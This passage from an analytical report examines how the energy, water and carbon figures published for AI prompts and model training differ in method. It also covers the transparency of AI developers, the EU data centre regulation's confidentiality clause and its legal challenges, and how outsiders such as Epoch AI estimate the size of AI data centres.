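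| The same machines at the average US PUE | 0.22 × 1.45 | 0.32 |
| The mean prompt instead of the median | 0.24 × 2.7 | 0.65 |
| Plus a share of the example training run | 0.24 + 0.73 | 0.97 |
| An answer 15 times as long | 0.24 × 13 | 3.1 |
| A reasoning model | 0.24 × 30 | 7.2 |

**Idle capacity.** Companies keep spare machines running for busy periods and breakdowns. If an idle server draws 20% of the power of a busy one, a company with one idle server for every two busy ones uses 10% more electricity per prompt. This matches Google's figures of 0.02 Wh for idle machines on top of 0.20 Wh for busy ones. With equal numbers of idle and busy servers, the increase would be 20%. A small developer with uneven demand could easily have that many idle servers, and a benchmark on a fully loaded machine would not include the electricity they use.

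**Cooling overhead.** Google's data centres have an average PUE of 1.09. The same model on the same chips would use a third more electricity per prompt in a building with the US average of 1.45. Elsworth and colleagues treat the energy used by the network inside the data centre as negligible, whereas Garland and Heneghan add 10% for it.

**Some published figures are medians and others are means.** Elsworth and colleagues chose the median to describe a typical prompt because a few very demanding prompts would distort a mean. But only the mean can be multiplied by the number of prompts to get total energy use. Garland and Heneghan simulated requests to large commercial models and found a median of 0.297 Wh and a mean of 0.797 Wh, 2.7 times as high. The 10% of requests that used the most energy accounted for 57.8% of the electricity.

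Google's median is also unusual. Elsworth and colleagues calculate the average energy per prompt for each Gemini model, rank the models, and report the average of the model that handles the middle prompt. If 60% of prompts go to a small model that uses 0.24 Wh, 30% to one that uses 1 Wh, and 10% to one that uses 5 Wh, the median is 0.24 Wh and the mean is 0.94 Wh. If the small model's share then falls to 49% and the middle model's rises to 41%, the median jumps to 1 Wh while the mean rises only to 1.03 Wh. The published figure can therefore change sharply when a company routes its traffic differently, even if total electricity use hardly changes. Google has the data to publish the mean as well.

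OpenAI described its 0.34 Wh figure as an average. If that was a mean, and if Gemini's prompts vary as much as the simulated ones, Google's mean would be 0.65 Wh, nearly twice OpenAI's, even though Google's published figure is lower.

Longer answers take more energy. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that when queries are 15 times longer than usual, the median energy use rises about 13-fold, from 0.31 to 3.91 Wh. Mistral's figure is for a 400-token answer, but Google and OpenAI don't state the answer length for theirs.

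**Reasoning steps.** The last row of the table uses the 30-fold average from the tests that Ebert and colleagues describe. This average overlaps with the effect of length, so multiplying the last two rows together would count some of that effect twice. AI agents also raise energy use per request, because they call a model repeatedly to complete one request. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper on corporate emissions accounting, estimates 5 to 50 or more calls per request. At 0.24 Wh per call, 5 to 50 calls would use 1.2 to 12 Wh.

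Published figures can leave out the energy used for training. The example training run used about 72,600 MWh, which adds 0.73 Wh per prompt if the model answers 100 billion prompts, three times the energy of answering each one, but only 0.07 Wh if it answers a trillion. In the white paper's worked example, training makes up 32% to 56% of the emissions from using a leading model, depending on how many tokens the model produces before its developer retires it. No developer of a leading model publishes that token count.

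Researchers outside the companies also cannot see how many requests each server handles at once. Processing many requests together cuts the energy used per request, but some benchmarks process one at a time. Elsworth and colleagues point to two sets of measurements of Llama 3.1 70B that differ by a factor of six, at about 1.7 and 0.28 Wh per prompt. Oviedo and colleagues conclude that widely cited estimates are 4 to 20 times too high for large-scale services.

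That probably explains much of the gap between Google's figure and an outside estimate of 1.6 to 2.2 Wh for a medium-length Gemini prompt, which the white paper cites as an example. Some of the gap may also exist because the outside estimate describes a larger model than the one that handles Google's median prompt.

### Carbon and water

The same electricity use can give different carbon figures for a prompt, depending on whether emissions are market-based or location-based. Elsworth and colleagues multiply 0.24 Wh by 94 grams per kWh, Google's company-wide factor for 2024 after counting its clean energy purchases, and get 0.023 g. The grids that supply Google's data centres emitted an average of 345 grams per kWh, which would give 0.083 g. Other emissions, mostly from making the hardware, add 0.010 g in either case, so the total is 0.033 g by the market-based method and 0.093 g by the location-based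 one. Google published the lower figure, rounded to 0.03 g.

A company-wide average also hides where the computing happens. With the national emission factors that Garland and Heneghan list, the same 0.24 Wh would cause 0.01 g of emissions in France and 0.16 g in India.

Readers can easily confuse energy with emissions when a company reports reductions in both. Google's energy use per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, while the emissions from that electricity fell 47-fold because the market-based emissions factor also fell. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* mistakenly gives the 47-fold figure as the reduction in energy.

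Water figures vary even more. Google counts the water that evaporates in cooling its data centres, about 1.15 litres per kWh of computing energy, or 0.26 ml for the prompt. It leaves out the water that power stations use. Including that water, at the 1.29 litres per kWh estimated for electricity in Austin, Texas, would bring the total to about 0.57 ml. The EU's formula counts all the water a data centre takes in. Google evaporates about 80% of its intake, so under that formula its 1.15 litres per kWh would become about 1.44.

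Mistral's 45 ml is about 170 times Google's figure. Differences in the model, the length of the answer, the cooling system and the system boundary could all contribute to the gap, but the two published numbers are not enough to show how much each one does.

### What a typical figure does to a customer's estimate

Organisations that buy AI services need totals for their climate reports. The obvious method is to multiply a published per-prompt figure by the number of prompts staff send. Garland and Heneghan tested this for a representative Australian university with 20,000 students. Their model estimates the energy each request uses from its length, the size of the AI model and the speed of the hardware, then adds up a year of simulated use.

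The university's students and staff send an estimated 17.2 million messages a year at 2026 levels of use. Multiplying that by the median of 0.297 Wh per message gives 5.1 MWh, but the full model gives 17.3 MWh, 3.4 times as much. In a 2030 scenario with heavy use of agents, the simple method gives 19 MWh and the full model 287 MWh, about 15 times as much.

Using the mean instead of the median fixes much of the problem at today's level of use but not in the 2030 scenario. If the university also knew about the calls its software makes in the background, and multiplied all calls by the mean, it would account for 89% of its electricity in 2026 but only 39% in 2030. Agents read long documents and search results at each step, so their calls take more energy than an ordinary chat. A customer therefore needs to know what kinds of requests it makes as well as how many.

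These results come from a model with assumed inputs. Garland and Heneghan chose the mix of tasks, with 2% to 10% of requests going to the most demanding kind, and that choice affects how far the mean exceeds the median. The model's predictions were within a factor of two for 12 of 13 published speed tests that they had not used to build it. The range for 2026 use, from 3.1 to 47.1 MWh, is wider than the 3.4-fold correction.

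The 2030 result also assumes today's efficiency, and a 17-fold improvement would bring it back to the 2026 level. The direction of the error is more certain than its size, because a few demanding requests always pull the mean above the median. The amounts are also small, since 17.3 MWh a year is an average draw of about 2 kilowatts.

Companies that don't know how many prompts they send often estimate emissions from their spending. The white paper's example is a company that pays $100,000 a year for access to a leading model. Multiplying the bill by the industry average for emissions per dollar gives 13.4 tonnes of CO₂e. An estimate from the number of tokens gives 3.7 to 5.4 tonnes, and one from figures supplied by the developer gives 3.2 to 4.5 tonnes. The spending estimate is high here because leading models are expensive relative to the electricity they use. If a developer sold its service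 at a loss, the estimate could be too low.

### Training figures have the same problem

Few developers publish the energy they use to build a model. The fullest account comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, whose Olmo 3 family includes models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the power of each GPU at least several times a second, then multiplied it by 1.74 to account for the rest of the computing equipment and by a PUE of 1.2. They recorded every stage, including experiments and failed runs.

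| What the figure counts | Energy (GWh) |
|---|---|
| GPUs alone, final training runs | 0.93 |
| Whole data centre, final training runs | 1.95 |
| Plus synthetic data | 3.98 |
| Plus experiments and failed runs | 12.3 |

The first and third rows are calculated from published totals and conversion factors. All four figures describe the same family of models, but the largest is 13 times the smallest. A developer could report at least the first three on the EU's documentation form.

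Development took 82.2% of GPU time, not counting synthetic data. Morrison and colleagues put the share at about 50% for an earlier series of models with simpler training. A non-profit that publishes its research may experiment more, relative to the size of its models, than a company that trains much larger ones. But Morrison and colleagues cite an analysis of financial disclosures in which final runs took only 10% to 23% of research computing at three large AI companies, so a high development share doesn't seem limited to small models.

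They also found that the last stages of training took 17 times as much energy for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model as for the ordinary version. Most of that energy went into generating long practice answers, which averaged over 10,000 tokens. But the two versions share an earlier training stage that used far more energy. Including that stage, the reasoning model took only 6% more energy than the ordinary one (1,613 MWh versus 1,520 MWh).

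Figures for water use depend heavily on which water is counted. The main training cluster has a closed cooling system, so its cooling would count as using no water if only on-site use were included. Morrison and colleagues also count the water that power stations use, and estimate almost 16 million litres for the whole project.

For most other models, outsiders must estimate energy use from whatever the developer has released. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, tried this for the 897 models in an Epoch AI database. Only 131 entries gave both the training time and the number of chips. For another 103, they divided the training compute by the chips' peak speed and assumed 27% utilization. This gave estimates for 234 models, or 26% of the database.

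Morand and colleagues estimate that training energy rose exponentially between 2012 and 2025, even though chips became more efficient. In simulations, emissions kept rising even when the carbon intensity of electricity fell by up to 25% a year. They estimate that training GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, used 32.8 GWh. They assume that chips draw their maximum rated power throughout training, which probably makes individual estimates too high. A constant overestimate would not create an upward trend, but the 74% of models missing from the data could change its slope, especially if the developers of the largest models disclose least.

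Even when a developer publishes a training figure, others who repeat it may disagree about which models it covers. Meta reported emissions of 11,390 tonnes, which the white paper attributes to one model, Llama 3.3 70B. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) attributes the same number to the whole Llama 3 family.

### How many developers publish anything

Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable models released between 2010 and March 2025. They counted a disclosure as direct if the developer stated energy use or emissions, and as indirect if it released the training compute or the model itself, which lets others estimate energy use or emissions. No developer made a direct disclosure before 2019. The share of models with a direct disclosure peaked at 10% in 2022, the year OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and then fell sharply. By early 2025, most new models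 had neither kind of disclosure.

Disclosure was no more common among the most used models. On OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, 84% of the tokens in May 2025 went through models with no disclosure and 2% through models with direct disclosure. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of the public, since most people use AI through apps such as ChatGPT. But OpenAI did not publish its only figure for ChatGPT's energy use until June.

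The most thorough comparison between companies is Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition of a yearly assessment by researchers at Stanford and other universities. They scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what each discloses about its main model. Nine indicators concern computing:

- compute for the final training run
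- compute including research and development
- length of the final run
- type and amount of hardware
- compute provider
- energy
- carbon emissions
- water
- how the developer divides compute among its teams

Nine of the 13 companies name their compute provider, which Wan and colleagues consider especially easy to disclose. This was the only indicator about a model's inputs that a large majority of the companies met. IBM met all nine indicators. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 of the 34 points available for data, computing and other inputs, and Mistral and Midjourney scored none.

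Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the energy, carbon or water used to build their models. The exceptions were IBM, Meta and Writer. Google and Mistral are among the ten, although both have published figures for a single prompt or answer. These indicators cover only building the model, and Mistral's study was of an older model than the one in the index. Even the three exceptions may not all have published figures, because a company can earn a point by explaining that another firm, such as its cloud provider, holds the information.

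Disclosure was falling in 2025, although average scores in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) exaggerate how fast. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then dropped to about 41, but only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the last two editions, and many became stricter. There is stronger evidence of a decline in what companies reported. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP and 570 to 760 MWh for its model in 2024, but gave neither figure in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report to the index fell from 74% to 30%. The 2025 edition assessed models released by May of that year, before the EU's documentation duties began, but those duties don't require companies to publish the documentation.

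When companies publish no figures, people rely on weak estimates. One widely repeated claim is that a ChatGPT request uses 3 Wh, ten times as much as a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues traced it to a 2023 remark about the cost of AI answers by John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, and a 2009 Google blog post that put a search at 0.3 Wh. Hennessy had no connection to OpenAI, and search technology had changed completely between 2009 and 2023. Google's later figure for a Gemini prompt is lower than its 2009 figure for a search.

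Luccioni and colleagues then read 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use. Of these, 53 gave the 3 Wh figure or the comparison with search, and only 5 called for caution or more transparency. Another 9% repeated a claim that training an AI model emits as much as five cars over their lifetimes. That claim came from a 2019 estimate for an automated search for a better model design, which used an unusual amount of computing. The same study included a training job that emitted under 12 kg.

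### Company sustainability reports

Large technology companies also publish yearly environmental reports, which give electricity use, water use and emissions for the whole business. Some of the factors used to calculate per-prompt figures come from these reports, such as the emissions per kWh that Elsworth and colleagues used for Google. Google's 2025 report shows that the company's market-based electricity emissions fell from 2023 to 2024 although its electricity use grew.

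The totals don't show how much energy AI uses because, as the white paper notes, providers don't separate AI computing from the rest of their cloud business. Suppose a company's electricity use rises from 25 to 32 TWh in a year. If its older services, such as video, email and storage, used the same amount as before, AI could account for the entire 7 TWh increase. If those services made up all of the original 25 TWh and grew by 10%, AI's share of the increase would be 4.5 TWh. The company would report the same totals in both cases, and neither calculation would show how much AI it was already running or how much of the growth came from training.

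Figures for individual customers are only slightly better. Google's carbon report for cloud customers covers its Gemini service, but Garland and Heneghan note that it gives results by cloud service and billing account, not by user or query. Microsoft's emissions dashboard for its office software leaves out Copilot, the software's built-in AI assistant. When developers rent their computing, the electricity they use may appear only in the data centre owner's totals.

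## Does commercial confidentiality justify keeping the figures secret?

The European Commission holds yearly energy and water figures for hundreds of individual data centres, from which outsiders could learn much more than they can from company totals. Article 5(5) of its 2024 regulation on data centre reporting requires officials to keep these figures confidential. Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed that clause to protect commercial secrets. Some of those secrets are real, but they are mostly in figures the EU doesn't collect, such as chip counts and monthly loads.

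### How the clause got into the law

In December 2023 the European Commission published a draft of the regulation, *First phase of the establishment of a common Union rating scheme*, for consultation. Under the draft, the public would have seen only totals and averages for each country and for the EU. But the draft had no rule on confidentiality, so a journalist or a rival company could have asked for one site's figures under EU laws on access to documents and environmental information.

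On 15 January 2024, the last day of the consultation, DIGITALEUROPE (2024) proposed a new paragraph to close that route. Microsoft submitted the same paragraph, as Schmidt and Joyner (2026) reported in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, an investigation for the journalism group Investigate Europe.

The proposal and the adopted clause both require officials to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators". Both cite the same two EU laws and classify the information as affecting the commercial interests of operators and owners. The Commission narrowed the wording slightly by limiting it to "individual data centres" and leaving out the indicators, such as PUE, that it calculates from the reports. It also used most of a paragraph that the association had drafted for the preamble to explain the reasons for secrecy.

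DIGITALEUROPE got only part of what it asked for. It wanted officials to erase each report within two years, which would have deleted the first round of data by September 2026, while the Commission was still using it for its study on minimum standards. It also asked for ten items to be removed from the reporting form, but the Commission kept eight of them.

The Commission denies copying industry text, according to AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026). An EU official told Schmidt and Joyner anonymously that confidentiality had always been part of the proposal and that the final text reflected many comments. The claim about confidentiality is partly true, since the draft already limited the database to publishing totals, but the draft did not stop officials from considering a request for one site's data on its merits. In early 2025 a senior Commission official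 reminded national authorities by email that they had to keep data on individual sites confidential.

Microsoft told Schmidt and Joyner that it supports greater transparency and is taking further steps towards it while protecting confidential business information. DIGITALEUROPE did not respond to them.

### The conflict with the directive

The clause is hard to reconcile with the law it implements. Annex VII of the European Parliament and Council's Energy Efficiency Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2023), lists the facts that operators must publish about each site, apart from trade secrets. They include installed power, data traffic, and energy and water use. The directive makes the European database public only "on an aggregated level", so operators were supposed to publish figures for their own sites while the Commission published totals.

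In the preamble to its regulation, the European Commission concluded from these two rules that officials must keep all the reported figures confidential, since trade secrets must stay private and the database is public only in aggregate. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the trade-secret exception protects particular facts, and the rule on aggregates governs what the Commission puts online, not how it answers requests. Elsewhere in the preamble, the Commission expects operators to make each site's information public.

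Article 5(5) binds the Commission and national governments but not the operators. An operator may therefore publish its own figures, and national law can require it to. The data centre industry's own association, EUDCA, concedes in *EU Reporting Scheme for data centres Explained* (2024) that the directive and the clause are "hard to reconcile" and expects each government to choose between them.

AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* reports that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the trade association Bitkom have lobbied Germany to treat figures for individual sites as business secrets, citing harmonisation with EU rules as a reason. If they succeed, a clause that binds only officials will have helped end publication by operators as well.

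A delegated regulation cannot lawfully contradict the directive it is based on, so a court could strike down the clause on this ground alone. The Commission's best defence is probably that no contradiction exists, because the clause covers only files held by officials and does not affect publication by operators.

### The challenge under the Aarhus Convention

The broader legal objection to secrecy rests on the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. The EU joined it in 2005. Governments may cite commercial confidentiality to refuse a request, but they must interpret that ground narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure.

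Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, an analysis by London barristers, discusses two decisions against blanket refusals to disclose information. In Case C-266/09, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2010 that officials must weigh the competing interests in each case. A legislature can set criteria to help them, but it can't do the weighing in advance. The committee that oversees the convention reached a similar conclusion about Slovakia, whose nuclear authority had declared a list of information secret. It found that unconditional secrecy for whole categories of environmental information breached the convention.

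Article 5(5) looks much like the Slovak list, since it covers every figure and allows no exceptions. The case against it is strong but could fail. EU courts have let the Commission presume that some kinds of files, such as those from state aid investigations, are confidential, as long as the person requesting them can rebut the presumption. The Commission could defend the clause as such a presumption, but its wording doesn't allow any rebuttal.

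The Commission also relied on commercial interests alone. Microsoft had warned of cyberattacks too, but the clause doesn't invoke the treaty's separate exception for public security, so commercial harm has to justify all the secrecy.

Commercial interests count for even less when the information concerns emissions. Transparency International EU's *Where transparency protects the climate* explains that, under the EU's own rules on applying the convention, the public interest in disclosing such information overrides commercial interests. It is unclear how much of the database would count as information on emissions. There is a good case for including energy from backup generators, which burn fuel on site, and there may be one for waste heat. The case is weaker for grid electricity, because the emissions come from power stations elsewhere.

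Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could breach EU transparency rules. One was Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the convention's compliance committee and could not recall a comparable case. On 19 May 2026, a month after the investigation appeared, 35 members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to delete the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap 'unlawful' secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

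By then the European Commission had proposed a much smaller change. The March draft of its label rules, *Establishment of a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), kept the clause and exempted only the information on the label, "in the form in which it appears on the label". For example, officials could confirm that a site's PUE is in class B, but not that it is 1.23.

Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch non-profit newsroom, lodged a complaint with the convention's compliance committee in late September, shortly after the Commission adopted the label. For its *Data Centre Silence* (2026), reporters had requested the full set of figures in all 27 member states and a sample from the Commission. Its *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) objects that the label replaces real quantities with efficiency ratios. The objection is sound, because a site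 with a PUE of 1.15 earns an A whether it uses 10 GWh a year or 10,000.

According to Stanciuc's *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use* (2026), the committee was due to decide in November whether to admit the complaint. As of early December, there was no public sign of a decision.

A finding against the EU might not change much quickly. The committee can't annul an EU law, and Transparency International EU counts five earlier findings against the EU under the convention, two of them in cases still open. Suing in a national court might work better. Anyone whose request a government refuses can do this, and the court can ask the Court of Justice whether Article 5(5) is valid.

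### What a competitor could work out

Even if the clause is unlawful, the industry's worry may be justified. In a submission quoted by Landmark Chambers, Microsoft warned that energy and traffic figures would show competitors which markets are busiest and therefore where to invest. DIGITALEUROPE argued that rivals could work out an operator's hardware and services, especially by combining several figures. For an AI developer, the most valuable secret at stake is probably how much compute it is putting into its next model.

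The example cluster shows how much each kind of figure would reveal. Suppose its 20,000 accelerators are the only equipment on a site, the worst case for secrecy. The site trains a model at its full load of 33.6 MW for 90 days, then answers customers' requests at 60% of that load for the rest of the year, using about 206,000 MWh in total.

| Figure | What a competitor could estimate | What would stay hidden |
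|---|---|---|
| Yearly energy | About 17,500 to 23,300 accelerators; at most 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training | Whether the site trained anything, and when |
| Monthly energy | Also the dates of the training run, and its compute to within a factor of about three | What the model can do |
| Number and type of chips | Peak speed of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and the cost of the hardware | How the developer uses the chips |

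A competitor could use a site's yearly energy total to estimate how many accelerators it has. Dividing the total by the hours in a year and by a PUE of 1.2 gives an average IT load of 19.6 MW. Large AI sites typically average 60% to 80% of their capacity, which implies 24.5 to 32.7 MW of equipment, or 17,500 to 23,300 accelerators at 1.4 kW each. Epoch AI already publishes estimates of the largest sites' capacity, so for those sites the yearly total would sharpen a competitor's estimate without revealing much that is new.

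The electricity figure would reveal even less about training. The site could have done anything from no training, if it only served customers, to about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, if all the electricity went into training. That upper limit is nearly three times what the run actually used. The figure would also be old, since a run that finished in March 2026 would first appear in the report due in May 2027.

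**Monthly energy.** The site uses about 24,200 MWh in 30 days at full load and about 14,500 MWh at 60% load. A competitor who saw three months at the higher level and then a drop could guess that a training run had ended, and could estimate its compute if they knew the type of chip. If the figures were published a few weeks after each month, rivals might learn of a new model before its launch, which is a secret worth protecting. The pattern would be much harder to see at a site with many customers.

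The EU collects only yearly totals, so this objection doesn't support Article 5(5). It applies more to the hourly and peak figures that Senators Warren and Hawley want from American sites.

The number and type of chips reveal the most, because they show how large a training run the site could complete in a given time and how much the developer has invested. At an assumed $30,000 each, the 20,000 accelerators cost $600 million. The EU form includes neither the number of chips nor the number of racks, which DIGITALEUROPE gave as an example of a figure that would expose an operator's hardware.

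The association is right that figures reveal more in combination. The EU form includes installed IT power and the floor area of the computer rooms. If the example site reported 28 MW in 4,000 square metres, its density would be 7 kilowatts per square metre, several times that of an ordinary server room. Competitors could tell that the site houses AI chips. This is seldom a secret for a large AI site, but a smaller operator might want to hide a change of business.

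Costs are harder to infer. At an assumed $80 per MWh, the site's electricity costs about $16 million a year. The chips cost $120 million a year if they last five years. Electricity is therefore about 12% of the combined cost, and a rival that learned how much the site uses would still have to guess the price per MWh.

Companies that rent out data center space have a better case for confidentiality than AI developers. At a colocation site with a single tenant, publishing the site's total also discloses the tenant's. An operator may also want to hide how full its building is. Suppose a building can support 20 MW of computing equipment and reports 52,600 MWh of computing energy for the year. Its average load is 6 MW, or 30% of capacity, and a customer negotiating a lease would know that the operator needs tenants. The operator could prevent this by publishing the energy and withholding the capacity,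 but that wouldn't work for the many operators that advertise their capacity.

Microsoft's point about where to invest is weaker. Property consultants already sell research on demand for data centres in each region. Competitors also learn little about local demand from a training site, because developers can train models far from their users. If the figures did attract new competitors to a busy region, the companies already there would lose business, but their customers would benefit. The Aarhus Convention protects commercial information only where a "legitimate economic interest" is at stake.

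Meta has for several years listed the electricity and water use of individual data centres, including those it owns in Sweden, Denmark and Ireland. Google publishes water use by site. Both companies are members of DIGITALEUROPE and compete with other large AI developers. Their example suggests that a company that runs its own sites can bear the harm from publishing yearly totals, though it is weaker evidence about colocation operators.

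### Would operators stop reporting?

The Commission worries internally that operators might stop reporting if each site's figures became public, according to sources who spoke to Schmidt and Joyner. The worry is reasonable, because a regulator with poor enforcement depends on operators' goodwill. But even with secrecy guaranteed, only about 36% of eligible sites appear to have reported, and nobody knows whether publication would have pushed the share lower.

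Weak enforcement probably explains more of the missing reports. EUDCA notes that each country sets its own penalties, and that countries yet to write the directive into national law probably have none. Publishing the figures might even help enforcement, since residents and journalists could notice that a nearby site was missing from the list and tell the authorities.

Secrecy also makes the published totals hard to interpret. Stanciuc cites Commission figures of 20.7 TWh of electricity and more than 8 million cubic metres of water for 2025. The electricity figure is about 30% of the IEA's estimate for 2024. In the Commission's data, electricity use grew by 26% and water use by 52%, but outsiders can't tell how much of that growth comes from more sites reporting.

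### Power stations already publish more

According to Lighthouse Reports, rules like the EU's are standard in other industries. In electricity generation, for example, European grid operators publish the output of every generating unit of 100 MW or more for each trading period, within days. The EU also publishes the yearly emissions of each power station and factory in its carbon market, by name.

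Anyone can estimate how much fuel a gas-fired power station burned from its emissions, because burning one MWh of natural gas releases about 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A station that emitted a million tonnes burned about 5 TWh of gas. At 55% efficiency, it generated about 2.7 TWh of electricity. If gas cost €30 per MWh, the fuel cost about €150 million, and fuel makes up most of such a station's running costs. Competing generators sell an identical product, and their market still works even though they can estimate each other's costs this way.

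The EIA plans to release only aggregates from its data centre survey, but it publishes monthly generation and fuel use for individual American power plants. It withholds the fuel prices paid by plants that sell in competitive markets. Its treatment of power plants is a useful model because it makes quantities public while keeping those prices private.

Power stations are an imperfect precedent for data centres. Governments publish these figures because power stations pollute on site, and because traders with inside information could exploit the electricity market. A data centre is more like a factory that buys its electricity, and most factories don't have to publish how much they use. Some data centres are in the carbon market because of the size of their backup generators, but their published emissions cover only the fuel they burn themselves. A data centre's monthly load might also reveal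 a product that its owner is still developing, which a power station's output doesn't. The comparison therefore supports publishing a data centre's yearly totals much more strongly than publishing its monthly load.

### Ways to protect sensitive figures

**Delay** suits figures that become less useful to competitors over time. Monthly loads published a year late would rarely reveal an unreleased model. But planners and residents would see old figures in a growing industry. If a site's electricity use grew by 26% a year, a two-year-old figure would be only 63% of current use.

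**Ranges** hide the exact value. If the bands doubled in size at each step, the example site would fall between 200,000 and 400,000 MWh, and a competitor's estimate would widen from 17,500–23,300 accelerators to about 17,000–45,000. But the site could nearly double its consumption without changing band, and its neighbours would not know about the increase. The top range also needs an upper limit, which the label's largest size category lacks.

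**Aggregation** combines several sites into one figure. The EU requires at least three sites per published category because, if a total covered only two companies' sites, each company could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. With three companies, each learns only the sum of the other two. Aggregation protects companies well and suits climate policy, but it doesn't help people who live near a particular site.

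**Case-by-case claims** come closest to what the directive prescribes. Operators would publish everything in Annex VII except entries whose publication they could show would cause a specific harm. Kristina Irion, an information law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, recommended this approach to Schmidt and Joyner.

Pollution registers offer a working model. Factories that report to the US Toxics Release Inventory can keep the identity of a chemical secret, but they must justify the secrecy when they file, and they still publish the quantity they released. Under the EU's pollution register, a government that withholds information about a facility must state what type of information it withheld and why.

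The main drawback is the work of judging claims. If all of the roughly 2,140 eligible EU sites claimed secrecy for five entries each, officials would have about 10,700 claims to decide. At an hour per claim, that would be a year's work for six or seven full-time staff. Operators might also claim secrecy for everything out of caution. Regulators could discourage this by rejecting claims for figures that comparable companies already publish, such as yearly energy use.

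The EU already uses **confidential filing** with a regulator for every figure. It makes most sense for chip counts, monthly loads and customer names, which officials may need but competitors could exploit. The drawback is that the public has to trust officials to use the data and notice errors. The Commission considered a fifth of the data unreliable, and nobody outside government could help find the mistakes.

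## Should the location and size of AI data centers be public?

Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they cover hundreds of acres, satellites can photograph their cooling equipment, and many local governments put building and air-quality permits online. For the biggest sites, official secrecy therefore mostly affects people who live nearby, who may hear about a project only after officials have approved it. Outsiders know much less about how companies use the computers inside.

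### How outsiders estimate a site's size

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, its researchers find sites through news stories, company announcements and their own earlier work, then study satellite images. Modern AI servers give off so much heat that most sites need large cooling units on the roof or beside the building. The images show the type, number and size of these units, and Epoch AI estimates how much heat they can remove from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, so cooling capacity is a good guide to power:

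IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI calculates the power of the whole site by multiplying IT power by a peak PUE, normally 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators.

Permits provide a check on estimates made from images. Data centres usually need air-quality permits for their diesel backup generators, and these permits list the generators' capacity, which often matches the site's peak load. For one Google building, the cooling capacity estimated from images was 210.5 MW, and the estimate based on the water flow stated in a permit was about 212 MW.

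Epoch AI's cooling estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other figures it had for comparison. That range probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted the method using the same figures. Their usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4, is a safer guide. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

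The site at Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns, shows how to combine the sources. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power of one building there, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the IT power of each of the eight buildings at 103 MW, enough for about 50,000 NVIDIA B200 accelerators at 2.1 kW each, including their share of the servers and network. A B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so one building has the computing power of about 127,000 H100s.

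| Estimated date | Buildings running | IT power | Equivalent in H100s | Main evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | Satellite image, announcement by the site's developer, Crusoe |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | Completion date in a state filing |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | Images, and an Oracle statement from April |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | Oracle's call with investors |
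| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Time that an earlier building took |

Oracle told investors in September that six buildings provided 618 MW, or exactly 103 MW each. Crusoe had already reported that figure, so the match shows only that two companies involved in the project agree and doesn't test the satellite method. Without such company statements, a factor of 1.4 uncertainty in either direction would put the site anywhere from about 590 to 1,150 MW.

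The dates are less certain than the sizes. Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished in March, but Oracle said in April that only 200 MW was running, so Epoch AI assumed they started in May. The date in the last row, which covers a quarter of the site's capacity, is based on a comparison with building 3. Building 8 looked in March 2026 much as building 3 had in September 2025, so Epoch AI assumed it would take the same seven months to start running. But by the date in the table, building 3 took nearly eight months, which would mean the last two buildings start in late November.

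Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. It lists 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. A year earlier, it tracked 13 American sites with about 15% of world capacity, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Most of the 99 sites are still in the United States. Epoch AI says it probably misses many sites below 100 MW, and it has less information where governments don't publish permits.

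Power is also a poor guide to computing capacity unless the type of chip is known. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Chinese site with 170 MW of IT power has the capacity of 81,000 H100s. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.8 at Abilene, because Huawei's chips are less efficient.

### What the images cannot show

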